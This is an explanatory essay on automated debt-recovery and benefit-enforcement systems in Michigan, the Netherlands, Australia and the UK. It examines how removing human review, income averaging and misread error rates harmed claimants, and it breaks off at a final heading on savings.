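# What automated debt recovery scandals show about removing human review from enforcement

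## How a debt is enforced, and five systems that cut back the human checks

Governments sometimes pay people more in benefits than they are entitled to, for example when someone on unemployment benefit earns more than they reported, or when a parent moves abroad and goes on receiving child benefit. The agency that overpaid can then claim the excess back. Recovering these debts has long been routine office work, but over the past two decades agencies in the United States, the Netherlands, Australia and the United Kingdom have handed parts of it to software. Several of them demanded money or stopped payments based on the software's output before any official had looked at the case. Courts, auditors and public inquiries later found that many of the people affected had done nothing wrong.

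Here, *human review* means that a person with the information, time and authority to change a decision checks it before it takes effect. An official who approves a list of names without access to the files behind them does not meet this definition. An *automated decision* is one that software produces without human review.

### From a suspicion to a payment

Enforcement usually starts with data matching. The agency compares what a claimant reported with records from another source, such as an employer or airline, and looks for discrepancies. A discrepancy does not prove a debt, so the agency has to work out whether the person owes money and how much. It notifies the person, reviews any response and decides. If it decides that the person owes money, it takes the money from future benefits, wages, a bank account or a tax refund. The person can appeal, usually to the agency first and then to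 a tribunal or court. If the agency was wrong, the last step is to pay the money back. Agencies do not always follow this order. In 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, stopped child benefit as soon as it opened an enquiry, before asking the claimant any questions.

Australia offers the clearest picture of what a caseworker used to do. Catherine Holmes led a royal commission, a public inquiry with power to demand evidence, into the debt scheme known as Robodebt. Her overview, which the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprinted, describes the older routine at the Department of Human Services, the agency that paid benefits. The department already matched its records against the tax office's. Each year it picked about 20,000 files with the largest gaps and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file and contacted the recipient to see whether the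 gap had a simple explanation. If it had none, the officer required the employer to supply more exact pay records, and only then might a debt follow.

Some of this is evidence-gathering, because payslips show in which fortnight the money came in and a yearly tax total does not. The conversation also matters because the person often knows why two records disagree. Northern Express (2025), a Michigan newspaper, described the case of a woman named Martin who drew unemployment benefit while she held a part-time job. Her employer paid her every two weeks, but the state wanted weekly figures, so she halved each payment and reported that. The employer reported what she had earned in each actual week, the figures did not match, and the state's software recorded fraud with no official involved. The dispute lasted a year and a half, and Martin learned the details of the claim against her only at the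 end. An official with both sets of figures could probably have resolved the mismatch in one call.

Other checks require judgement about records that look clearer than they are. HMRC used travel data to find parents who might have left the country, and in a 2024 pilot its experienced staff first searched payroll records for signs that the parent still worked in Britain. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, lists what those staff had to allow for: gaps in pay, occupational pensions, employers that might be international, and company directors, for whom a payroll entry is weaker evidence of living in the UK. The staff removed 12% of the matches this way, and HMRC kept paying those parents without opening an enquiry.

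An official can also drop a correct claim or agree to instalments if the sum is too small to bother with or the person is ill or homeless. According to Holmes, nobody knows how many of the debts that Robodebt recovered were smaller than the cost of recovering them.

People who handle many cases also notice when something is wrong. Compliance officers at the Australian department raised problems with Robodebt in early 2016, in conversation and in writing, months before its full launch, as the public policy scholar Moynihan recounts in *Robodebt*. In January 2017, a staff whistleblower complained that officers "are not allowed to check the results" against evidence the person or employer had already provided. The complaint appears in *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a selection from the commission's findings by the advocacy group Self Employed Australia. If the complaint is right,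 the department still had staff who could check the results but had told them not to.

The slow pace of manual review was also a safeguard, though nobody designed it as one. At 20,000 files a year, the department would have needed about 43 years to work through the 866,857 mismatches that the Robodebt plan covered for its first three tax years alone. Officers therefore had to start with the worst cases, which Holmes thought had probably already yielded most of the money. The slow pace also limited how many people a bad method could hurt in any one month. From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 notifications a week.

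HMRC's enquiries rose similarly on a smaller scale, from 3,656 over about ten months of the 2024 pilot to 23,794 in about three months of 2025. When HMRC resumed in March 2026, it initially held new cases to 50 a week, deliberately restoring a limit that having few staff had once imposed automatically.

Caseworkers can still be unreliable, and their slowness leaves real overpayments uncollected. Before Michigan automated its unemployment system, the state auditor found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had collected no fraud penalties for more than three years, according to Carr, in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. Officers in Australia sometimes used the same rough arithmetic that later made Robodebt notorious, though in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement.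 But a caseworker had a chance to catch a mistake before it cost the person anything.

### Five systems

The five systems below vary enormously in size, and in how much of the process software took over.

| System | Dates | Recorded scale | What happened to people | Human step cut back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS, Michigan | October 2013 to August 2015 | About 40,000 people wrongly accused | Fraud finding and debt | Deciding whether there was fraud |
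| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | 2004 to 2019 | Tens of thousands of parents | Benefit stopped, full repayment | Fitting the claim to the mistake |
| Robodebt, Australia | 2015 to 2019 | 794,000 unfounded debts, 526,000 people | Debt | Checking files and asking employers |
| Targeted Compliance Framework, Australia | From 2018 | 964 unlawful cancellations, 2022 to 2024 | Payment suspended, cut or cancelled | Weighing circumstances before cancelling |
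| Child benefit checks, UK | August to October 2025 | 23,794 suspensions | Payment suspended | Payroll check before suspending |

**MiDAS.** The 2008 financial crisis left Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency owing the federal government $3.8 billion, and the state turned to private contractors for the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). According to Carr, the state wanted more efficiency, less fraud and more revenue. Charette (2018) reported that it also hoped to do without more than 400 workers, about a third of the agency's staff.

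The system went live in October 2013. In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), a federal court in the Eastern District of Michigan described how software raised the flag, generated the questionnaire, made the determination and then collected the debt. This removed the central step, in which an official decided whether the claimant had committed fraud. The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions on 28 August 2015, according to another document in the same lawsuit, *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020). Both Carr and Michigan Public (2022) put the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000, while Charette counted more than 34,000 in January 2018.

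**The Dutch childcare benefits scandal.** Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, stopped their payments and ordered them to repay everything they had received, sometimes over very small mistakes. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* covers the findings of a parliamentary commission under the MP Michiel van Nispen. The tax office admitted that it had put 11,000 people under extra scrutiny because they held dual nationality, and the scandal brought down the government in 2021.

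Software had a narrower role here than in Michigan, helping to choose whom to check. Much of the harm came from an all-or-nothing repayment rule, which officials enforced and the highest administrative court kept approving after its effects were known. The missing human check was someone with the power to demand only the disputed part of the money. This case is the weakest of the five as evidence about automation alone.

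**Robodebt.** The Australian government wanted to recover overpaid benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The package that contained the scheme was meant to save A$1.7 billion over five years, most of it from Robodebt. Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approved the plan on 25 March 2015, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people referred by the royal commission.

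The scheme, which had several official names, ran from July 2015 to November 2019 according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Taskforce establishment and inquiry outcomes*. Services Australia, the successor to the department that ran it, puts the first pilot in early 2015. The scheme compared the income people had declared with what their employers had reported to the tax office. Where detail was missing, it spread the total evenly over fortnights, a method known as income averaging. Carney's *Australian Social Services Scandals* (2026) counts 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people. Carney, a Sydney law professor, sat for decades on the tribunal that reviews benefit decisions and was among the members who ruled the scheme unlawful.

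The department removed almost all of the compliance officer's work in one step, including reading the file, contacting the person and writing to the employer. It intended the whole process to happen online in most cases. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) quotes Holmes's conclusion that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm.

Australia's **Targeted Compliance Framework** penalises jobseekers who miss the tasks required for income support, such as applying for a minimum number of jobs and attending appointments. It entered the law in 2018, though Carney dates its introduction to mid-2019, and it grew out of an expert review that had found most of the earlier penalties unwarranted. Jobseekers who miss a task without a valid reason can get a demerit point. As points accumulate, they move from the green zone to the warning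 zone and then to the penalty zone. Persistent failure leads to the loss of one week's payment, then two weeks', then the payment altogether.

People kept a role at several points. For example, private employment firms or public servants judge whether the jobseeker had a valid reason. In April 2022 the law began giving officials a choice about whether to cut or cancel a payment in the penalty zone, and requiring them to consider the person's circumstances first. The department responsible never built that choice into the system, so cancellations carried on automatically. The Ombudsman counted 964 people who lost their income support this way before a pause in July 2024, and another 45 whose payments the system cancelled automatically after the pause.

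Suspensions are far more common. According to figures from the consultancy Deloitte that Carney cites, 194,670 of the 641,135 people the framework covered in one quarter had a payment suspended.

**HMRC's child benefit checks.** HMRC loses money when parents move abroad and keep claiming child benefit, and until recently it had no dependable way to spot them. In a pilot under a data-sharing agreement, the Home Office, the ministry in charge of borders, matched claimants against airline records and gave HMRC the names of those who seemed to have been away for more than 12 weeks. Just 15 investigators ran the pilot, Civil Service World reported in *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*.

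For the launch in August 2025, HMRC planned to bring in experienced compliance staff from another benefit. Those staff were delayed, so it used temporary workers instead. Managers judged the payroll check too complicated for the temporary workers and moved it to the end of the process, after payments had been suspended. The National Audit Office traced that decision to a workshop in May 2025, where operations, analysis and policy staff felt able to make it themselves. By October HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. It then stopped opening new enquiries. HMRC told Parliament in a letter that it has since put a revised version of the exercise into routine use.

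The Targeted Compliance Framework and HMRC's checks cut off payments. Neither was built to raise debts, though some HMRC claimants told reporters that they had also received repayment demands. They belong with the other systems because suspending a payment affects a person in roughly the same way as collecting a debt, but sooner. A debt usually goes through a letter, a deadline and a collection notice before money leaves someone's account, and any of those steps can be delayed, while a suspended payment just doesn't arrive. Australia's unemployment payment already leaves recipients below the poverty line, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman said the effect of losing it could be "catastrophic".

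### Fixed rules and learned models

Most of these systems were software applying fixed rules that people had written, not artificial intelligence in the current sense. MiDAS used "logic trees", in which a given answer on a form led to a given result, according to *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit's appeal ruling in the Michigan lawsuit. Robodebt matched two databases and did some division. The Australian framework counts demerit points. HMRC's exercise searched travel records for names.

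The exception is the learned risk model that the Dutch tax office used to pick out benefit applications for closer checking. The designers of a learned model supply past cases instead of writing out the rule, and the software calculates from those cases how much weight to give each characteristic of a new case.

These cases still count as evidence about AI, because the question is what happens when an agency acts on software output without checking it, and that depends mostly on what the agency does after the software has finished. A debt notice reads the same whether a spreadsheet formula or a neural network produced the figure on it. Moynihan defines automation broadly, as using data to set default decisions, and includes both AI and simple algorithms run on administrative records. Moynihan doesn't oppose automation, which can spare people paperwork, as when health coverage renews automatically.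 But a default that takes something away should, in Moynihan's view, trigger a second review.

The analogy between fixed rules and learned models has limits. People can read a fixed rule before anyone runs it. Lawyers inside the Australian government did so in late 2014 and warned that averaging might not be lawful, but the scheme went ahead anyway. It would be harder to write such a specific warning about a learned model, because critics have much less to read. The victims of a fixed rule are also easier to find afterwards, because the rule goes wrong in the same way for everyone in the same position, while a learned model's mistakes may be more scattered.

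Unlike these five systems, a current AI model can read a payslip, ask a follow-up question and compare the answer with the file. The systems' records are therefore a poor guide to how often such a model would be wrong about a debt, but they show much more clearly how a wrong answer harms the person when nobody checks it first.

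## Working out whether a debt exists

To claim money back, an agency has to show that it paid someone more than the law allowed. Whether it did depends on facts such as what the person earned in a given fortnight, why a job ended or how much a parent paid a nursery. The agencies in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands often lacked those facts, so they applied a formula or a blanket rule to the similar information they had.

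### Dividing a year by 26

In Australia, a person's benefit rate for a fortnight depends on their income in that fortnight. People with casual or part-time work therefore reported their earnings every fortnight, and the department paid them accordingly. The tax office recorded only the total each employer had paid a person during a financial year.

According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, Robodebt's software spread a person's annual pay evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the fortnightly average with the income the person had reported. Wherever the average was higher, it counted the difference as undeclared income. The department invited the person to prove otherwise. If they did not, it demanded repayment of the benefit they would not have been entitled to with the extra income.

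A student might earn A$15,600 over 13 fortnights, then stop work and claim benefit for the other 13, correctly reporting no earnings. Averaged over all 26 fortnights, the student's income is A$600 a fortnight. Under a simplified version of the income test, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$150, so an income of A$600 reduces it by A$225. Over the 13 fortnights on benefit, this produces a debt of A$2,925, even though the student owes nothing.

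The employer reported the right total and the student reported the right fortnightly income, but the calculation relied on the false assumption that the student earned the same amount every fortnight.

A little algebra shows how the error behaves. Write r(x) for the cut in benefit when someone earns x in a fortnight, so that r(x) = 0.5 × (x − 150) above A$150 and zero below it. For each fortnight on benefit:

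- alleged debt = r(average income) − r(reported income)
- true debt = r(actual income) − r(reported income)
- error = alleged debt − true debt = r(average income) − r(actual income)

Reported income drops out of the last line, so reporting honestly does nothing to reduce the error. Someone who declared every cent owes nothing, and the whole alleged debt is error. The error also tends to go against the recipient, because people claim income support when their earnings are low, and an average that includes their better months will usually be higher than what they earned while claiming.

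Averaging can also undercharge people who hid income. Suppose a man earns A$800 a fortnight during 13 fortnights on benefit, reports none of it, and earns nothing for the rest of the year. Under the same simplified test, he owes 13 × A$325, or A$4,225. His average over the year is only A$400 a fortnight, so averaging would produce a bill of 13 × A$125, or A$1,625. That is less than half of what he owes, and the honest student's bill would be nearly twice as large as his.

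The software often spread the pay over the period of employment that the employer had given the tax office, instead of dividing it by 26. For a short job, this could be much closer to the truth. But employers did not have to give dates more exact than the financial year, according to Holmes's overview as excerpted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a post on a law blog. A summer job could therefore look like 12 months of work. The online system also sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it could count the same wages twice when it failed to match two versions of an employer's name.

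By 2017 the department was also using the averaging assumption to decide whom to pursue. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019), filed in a test case, describes how the department added up the year's pay from the relevant employers, multiplied it by the share of the year that the person had spent on benefit, and compared the result with what the person had reported. For the student above, that means comparing half of A$15,600, or A$7,800, with reported earnings of zero. The difference makes the student look suspicious, but the debt calculation can't confirm that suspicion because it relies on the same assumption.

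Before Robodebt, a mismatch like this one was at most a reason for an officer to investigate. Under the new scheme, the tax office figure became the department's main source on a person's earnings, and the department could raise a debt from it without confirmation from the employer or the recipient. Some recipients did log on and confirm that the employer and the total for the year were correct, but nobody had warned them that the department would then average the total and bill them based on the result. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

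### How many people had steady earnings

Averaging works for people whose pay never changes, so its accuracy depends largely on how many benefit recipients had steady pay. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher at the Australian National University, used the government's own data to answer this question in *Report to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). The data covered the financial years from 2010–11 to 2018–19 and the types of payment received by about 91% of the people reviewed between 2016 and 2019.

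Among recipients who had any income, under 3% of those on youth payments had stable income over the year, compared with about 5% of those on Newstart (the main unemployment payment) or Austudy (for older students) and between 5% and 10% of those on parenting payments. More than 90% of recipients with variable income had periods when it differed from their own average by over A$100 a fortnight, and more than 80% had periods when it differed by over A$200. Under the simplified income test above, an error of A$200 in a fortnight's income can change that fortnight's benefit by A$100.

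Casual work explains some of this, since around 53% of Australian casual workers in 2014 had pay that varied between pay periods. People also often moved on and off benefits. About 783,000 people were on Newstart at the start of 2015–16, and during the year some 500,000 joined and 325,000 left. If someone leaves Newstart in October for a full-time job, most of their income for the year is wages earned after the benefit stopped.

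Governments had encouraged this pattern. Whiteford found that Parliament had amended social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to get recipients to take part-time and casual work, for instance by letting them keep more of their benefit when they did. Averaging produced false debts for the people who took this work. Whiteford had written about the method in 2017 and thought at the time that Centrelink, the government's benefits service, "couldn't possibly have done that".

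Whiteford's analysis shows that the assumption behind averaging was false for nearly everyone with earnings, which the department could have checked in its own data. The figures do not measure how many of the debts were wrong, because somebody with uneven pay may also have under-reported it, and only payslips or bank records can show whether they did.

### The Amato case

Deanna Amato worked for a café company throughout the 2011–12 financial year. In early 2012 she began a full-time degree, and from 21 March she qualified for Austudy. The tax office recorded A$24,811 in pay from the café for the year. Six years later the department divided that by 366 days, multiplied by 14, and treated her as having earned A$949.05 every fortnight. Amato told the royal commission that she had worked full-time only for the first half of the year, before she began to study.

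The calculation produced a debt of A$2,924.28. This was more than the A$2,882.20 of Austudy that the department had paid her for the period, because the calculation included a fortnight for which it had paid her nothing. The department added a penalty of A$291.10.

Amato sued in June 2019. On 9 July the department used its legal powers to require records from the café and her bank, and it had both sets within two weeks. Using her actual fortnightly figures, the department found that it had overpaid her by A$1.48 in one fortnight, underpaid her by A$3.81 in another, and should have paid her A$482.83 for the fortnight it had missed. Overall, it owed her A$485.16. It told her that she owed A$1.48 and that it would waive the amount.

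Victoria Legal Aid's *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (2019) set out Amato's case that the debt had been unlawful as well as wrong. Under the Social Security Act 1991, a benefit payment becomes a debt "if, and only if" a provision of the Act makes it one, and the relevant provision covers money the person was not entitled to receive. Entitlement to Austudy depends on income in each fortnight. An official who claims a debt therefore needs reason to think the person earned more in a particular fortnight than they reported. The lawyers argued that a yearly total gives no such reason, because it covers the wrong period.

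The lawyers made two further arguments from the design of the Act. It allows officials to spread income over longer periods in certain listed situations, which suggests that Parliament did not mean to allow it in others. It also lets the department demand information from employers, so there was no need to guess. They added that the instructions to staff had made matters worse. These allowed averaged tax data to count as "suitable information" for the calculation but excluded Amato's own fortnightly reports unless someone had verified them, although those reports were the only evidence on file about the right period.

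In 2017 a lawyer in the social services department advised that officials could act on averaged income "as a last resort" when a person had been given the chance to supply details and had not. The advice had some merit, since authorities often have to draw inferences from incomplete records when the person who holds the rest doesn't respond. But not responding doesn't show what the person earned in a given fortnight. According to Holmes, the advice cited no legislation or case law.

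No judge had to rule on that argument, because the government conceded the Amato case and it ended without a full hearing, as Victoria Legal Aid explains. The concession followed advice in September 2019 from the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. The court's orders of 27 November 2019, made with the consent of both sides, record that there was "no probative material before the decision-maker" (no evidence tending to prove the point) to support the assumption of equal fortnightly earnings, as quoted in The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*.

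The most precise statement of the law came from a class action. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Murphy (2021) declared, again with the government's consent, that a debt decision was not valid where the government had relied solely on averaged tax office data and had no evidence that the person was likely to have earned at a constant rate. Averaging could still be used when other evidence, such as a contract for a fixed salary, showed that pay was steady, but hardly any of the debts fitted that exception. Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, fewer than the 526,000 in Carney's later count. In 2023 the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that averaging, as the scheme used it, was neither accurate nor lawful.

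### Michigan's quarterly wages and disputed departures

Michigan has never published the rules inside MiDAS. Much of what the public knows about them comes from lawsuits and from lawyers who inferred them from their clients' cases. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* draws on both, and the agency declined to comment to Undark because of the litigation. The rules below are therefore allegations, though readers can check the arithmetic in one case.

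Kevin Grifka reported US$9,407.13 in earnings in 2015 before his employer laid him off in early February. He then claimed unemployment benefit. The agency later said he had earned US$723.62 in every week of the first quarter, including the weeks when he had no job. According to a federal lawsuit filed that year, the agency got this figure by dividing his earnings by the 13 weeks of the quarter, and the arithmetic matches. If Grifka worked for five of those weeks, he earned about US$1,880 in each and nothing in the other eight.

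This is Robodebt's assumption applied to a shorter period, and it fits unemployment benefit even less well. Almost everyone who claims that benefit has recently lost a job, and unless the job ended on the last day of a quarter, that quarter includes both wages and weeks without work. A rule that treats this combination as a sign of working while claiming will flag ordinary claims.

Michigan's software was inconsistent about averaging. It recorded fraud when Martin, the part-time worker described earlier, split each two-week payment evenly between the weeks. Yet the agency itself averaged a man's pay over a whole quarter, including weeks when he had no job, and treated the result as proof that he had lied.

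The lawsuits also describe a rule about why jobs ended. Workers can generally collect unemployment benefit if their employers lay them off, but not if they quit. When the worker and the employer gave different accounts, no one investigated. Anthony Paris, a lawyer whose legal centre in Detroit helped hundreds of people accused by MiDAS, told Undark that the system was programmed in these cases "to automatically assume that the employer was right".

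Paris represented Carmelita Colvin, who worked for a cleaning company. Her employer reported that she had quit. Colvin said the company had suspended her over a problem at a house she had cleaned with a colleague, and that when she never heard back, she assumed she had lost the job. In 2014 the agency accused her of fraud and demanded more than US$13,000. At a hearing in late 2019, the employer testified that she had relied on second-hand accounts from two other workers. An official could have learned this by asking the employer how she knew Colvin had quit. Employers also have a financial interest in the answer, because the payroll tax that funds the benefit generally goes up for companies whose former staff collect it.

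If the employer had been right, Colvin would have been ineligible, but that alone would not have made her a fraud. Fraud requires intent, and Colvin could have misunderstood her position and answered the form honestly. The law professor Michele Gilman told Undark that most overpayments come from mistakes on forms by the worker or the employer. Kohl reports in *Automated Stategraft* that someone in Michigan who had received US$10,000 and whom the agency labelled a fraud had to repay it with a US$40,000 penalty, plus interest. When the agency later reviewed a sample of the automated charges, it found that 93% were wrong.

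### All or nothing in the Netherlands

Dutch parents who use registered childcare receive a benefit that covers part of the cost. The tax office pays it in advance, based on the parents' estimates, and works out the final amount afterwards. For years the tax office read the law to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the cost were entitled to nothing.

Suppose a year of childcare costs €10,000. The benefit covers 80%, or €8,000, and the parents have to pay the other €2,000, but they can document only €1,800. The missing €200 might be a cash payment without a receipt or a mistake in adding up the invoices. If the benefit were based on the costs the parents could prove, it would be 80% of €9,800, or €7,840, and they would owe €160. Under the all-or-nothing reading, they owed the full €8,000, 50 times as much, and they had already spent it on childcare.

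This was a different kind of mistake from those in Australia and Michigan. The result would have been ruinous even if the tax office had every receipt in order and did the sums correctly, because the fault lay in how officials and judges read the law. Legal scholars still disagree about how much the law itself was to blame. The Council of State, which advises on bills, warned that the government's draft of the general legislation on means-tested benefits needed a hardship clause to prevent serious injustice, but the government left it out. Some scholars argue that the tax office and the courts could still have applied the law proportionately from the start.

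The Council of State also contains the highest court for disputes over childcare benefit, and for years that court accepted the all-or-nothing reading. The court abandoned that reading on 23 October 2019, five weeks before the orders in the Amato case. It held that, under the same legislation, the tax office could set the benefit in proportion to the costs parents had paid and had to weigh the parents' interests before reclaiming the full amount.

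### Could accurate data prove the debt?

Better records would not have corrected most of the calculations above, although agencies tend to respond to scandals like these by promising better data. A more useful test of any such rule is whether its input, if completely accurate, could establish the fact on which the law depends.

| Rule | Input | Fact the law depends on | Could an accurate input establish it? |
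|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt averaging | Pay over a year or a period of employment | Income in each fortnight on benefit | Only if pay was steady |
| MiDAS wage spreading | Pay over a quarter | Income in each week claimed | Only if pay was steady |
| MiDAS job-ending rule | Employer's statement that the worker quit | Why the job ended, and whether the claimant lied | No |
| Dutch all-or-nothing rule | Gap in proof of the parents' share | How much benefit was due | Yes, until the court changed its reading in 2019 |

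The Dutch rule passes the test for the period when the courts upheld it, because the test detects gaps between the data and the law but not cruel readings of the law. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework clearly fails, because even a perfect count of demerit points leaves out the circumstances that officials must weigh before cancelling a payment. HMRC's travel data, even if complete, would show where a parent had flown and not where the family lived.

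The test requires only the legislation and a description of the data, so a lawyer can apply it before anyone writes code or runs a pilot. It applies to learned models as well as fixed rules. A model trained on yearly totals might become quite good at predicting who had been overpaid, but it would still have no information about what a particular person earned in a particular fortnight.

A record that isn't enough to establish a debt can still be useful. A large gap between someone's yearly pay and their reported earnings is a sensible reason to investigate, because an overpayment is more likely in such cases. The Australian department had used tax data this way for years before Robodebt.

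## Measuring how often the system is wrong

Any method of choosing whom to investigate will flag some people who owe nothing. An agency can find out how many before it launches the method. But the error rate depends on what the agency divides by. A system that wrongly flags a tiny share of the people it screens can still be wrong about most of the people it flags.

### Two rates for the same mistakes

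Suppose an agency pays benefits to one million people and has overpaid 10,000 of them, a base rate of 1%. Its software flags 90% of the overpaid people and 2% of everyone else.

- Rightly flagged: 90% of 10,000 = 9,000
- Wrongly flagged: 2% of 990,000 = 19,800
- Flagged in total: 28,800

The system flags 2% of the people who owe nothing, which is its *false positive rate*. The *wrong share* is the fraction of flagged people who owe nothing, here 19,800 out of 28,800, or 69%. The supplier could still truthfully advertise that the software classifies 98% of people correctly, because it gets 979,200 of the million right.

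The wrong share is so high because people who owe nothing outnumber those who owe money by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging even 2% of them produces a lot of errors. If the agency had overpaid 10% of the million, the same software would flag 90,000 people rightly and 18,000 wrongly, and the wrong share would drop to 17%. An agency that tests its software on a batch of suspicious files and then runs it on everybody should therefore expect a much higher wrong share than it saw in the trial.

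For a base rate b, a catch rate c and a false positive rate f:

wrong share = f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + cb]

At a base rate of 1%, the agency would need a false positive rate of about 0.1%, a twentieth of its current rate, to bring the wrong share down to 10%. Few methods that rely on a single data source are likely to achieve that, so checking against a different source is very important.

### The travel data and the pilot

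Before launching its child benefit checks in 2025, HMRC estimated that the eligible claimants caught up in them would be less than 1% of all recipients and would face a "small additional administrational burden", according to the National Audit Office. The estimate was reasonable, but it did not show what share of the suspensions would be mistakes.

The Home Office's records came mainly from Advance Passenger Information, the details that carriers submit before a journey. These show that someone planned to travel, so a passenger who falls ill at the gate still appears to have left the country. The UK does not collect border control data on people leaving, and the Home Office's records of arrivals were not on the systems it used to share data. The pilot and the first rollout also used only flight data, so a family who flew out and came home by ferry appeared not to have returned. This error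 was especially likely in Northern Ireland, because people there often fly home to Dublin and drive across an open border.

The Home Office had told HMRC that the data could not establish where anyone lived and was only a starting point for enquiries. *63% of parents wrongly targeted in HMRC child benefit fraud crackdown*, from the Northern Irish news site The Detail, describes some of the people affected. One woman was in intensive care with sepsis when she had supposedly emigrated. Tina Pearson, a single parent in Yorkshire without a passport, received a letter saying she had moved to Spain, thought it was a scam and ignored it until her payment failed to arrive.

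For the pilot, HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office returned 4,262 matches. Routine checks, such as whether the claimant had died, removed 79, and the payroll check removed another 527. HMRC suspended payments to the other 3,656 and found that 2,245 were ineligible and 1,411 were eligible.

Those 1,411 people were about 0.7% of the eligible claimants in the sample, but 39% of the people whose payments HMRC stopped. The 2,245 ineligible claimants were only 1.1% of the sample. The true number of ineligible claimants is higher by the number of emigrants the travel data missed, which the pilot did not measure.

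HMRC regarded this as a success. It found fraud or error in 61% of these cases, compared with 50% in its other child benefit enquiries, and took the higher rate as confirmation that it could suspend payments immediately. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* quotes an internal document forecasting that 64% of the suspensions in the full rollout would prove correct.

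### What changed in the rollout

The rollout that began in August 2025 differed from the process HMRC had tested. HMRC postponed the payroll check and, without planning to, used travel data covering absences over the previous five years instead of the previous 12 months. The share of claimants that matched was about the same as before, so HMRC noticed the longer period only after the launch. The extra years made it more likely that a parent would come under enquiry for an absence that ended before the child was born.

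HMRC told the auditor that staff, not software, opened the enquiries and suspended the payments. In the busiest week, staff opened 5,240 enquiries. Under the new procedure, they did not check payroll records first, which would have shown them many of the mistakes.

The National Audit Office compared the two stages by counting every match that HMRC investigated, including those that the payroll check cleared.

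| Outcome by April 2026 | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Cleared by payroll check | 527 (13%), before suspension | 5,327 (22%), after suspension |
| Still open | 0 | 628 (3%) |

This report gives the pilot's success rate as 54%, while HMRC gave it as 61%. Both figures are correct. HMRC divided by the number of enquiries it opened, and the auditor divided by the number of matches, including the 527 people who avoided an enquiry because of the payroll check.

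As a rough estimate from the table, 5,327 people would have kept their payments if HMRC had run the payroll check first. That is more than a third of the 14,156 eligible claimants it suspended. But 8,829 of the remaining 18,467 suspensions, or 48%, would still have hit eligible people. The payroll check cannot help parents who are self-employed or live on benefits, and The Detail reports that they make up the majority of cases. HMRC's decision to stop payments before asking, which it had already made in the pilot, is what harmed these parents.

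### Why the count kept changing

HMRC's published count of the eligible people it had suspended quadrupled in a month, rose again, and then fell by more than 3,000. In September 2026, HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, sent the Treasury Committee restated monthly figures that make it possible to separate the causes of these changes. The table compares the figures HMRC first gave for each date with those in his letter (Marks, 2026).

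| Position at | Eligible, as first published | Eligible, as restated | Found ineligible, as restated | Still open, as restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of October 2025 | 3,673 | 2,500 | 600 | 20,800 |
| End of November 2025 | 14,994 | 10,800 | 1,000 | 12,000 |
| End of December 2025 | 17,048 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 |
| 27 July 2026 | 14,400 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 |

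Most of the early rise came from HMRC working through its enquiries. The figure of 3,673 covered people whose eligibility HMRC had confirmed by 31 October, when nearly all the enquiries were still open. It was not an estimate of the total, though it was easy to read as one. HMRC then ran a simplified payroll check on all the open cases and let claimants confirm their eligibility by phone, and the number jumped.

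The fall from 17,048 to 13,700 had a different cause, a recording error. HMRC had included cases it screened at the start but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of a letter Marks sent in March.

The percentages were even more misleading than the counts. At the end of November, HMRC had found only 4.3% of the suspended claimants ineligible, and an MP cited that figure to The Detail as the proportion claiming incorrectly. But the eligible cases closed first, because eligible people are more likely to answer letters than people who have emigrated. In January, Marks told the Treasury Committee, in *Work of HM Revenue and Customs* (2026), that about 5,600 open cases involved people who had not responded and whom HMRC deemed to have left the country. He expected the ineligible share to settle between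 30% and 50%, and it is now 39%.

In June 2026 the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* gave the lowest figure, reporting that "over 8000" eligible claimants had lost payments without warning. This appears to be the 8,829 people in the auditor's table who proved their eligibility during an enquiry. It leaves out the 5,327 whom the late payroll check cleared, although HMRC had suspended their payments too. The best figure for the number of eligible people whose payments stopped is the latest one, about 14,400, or 61% of the closed cases.

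Even that figure could be too high or too low. HMRC lowered its standard of evidence when it accepted confirmation by phone, and it acknowledged that the simplified payroll check would favour claimants, so some of the 14,400 may have been ineligible. But HMRC also ended payments to people who did not reply, and failing to reply is weak evidence of emigration, as Pearson's case shows. In the pilot, HMRC reversed about 14% of its findings of ineligibility on appeal, according to The Detail.

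### The savings and the second rollout

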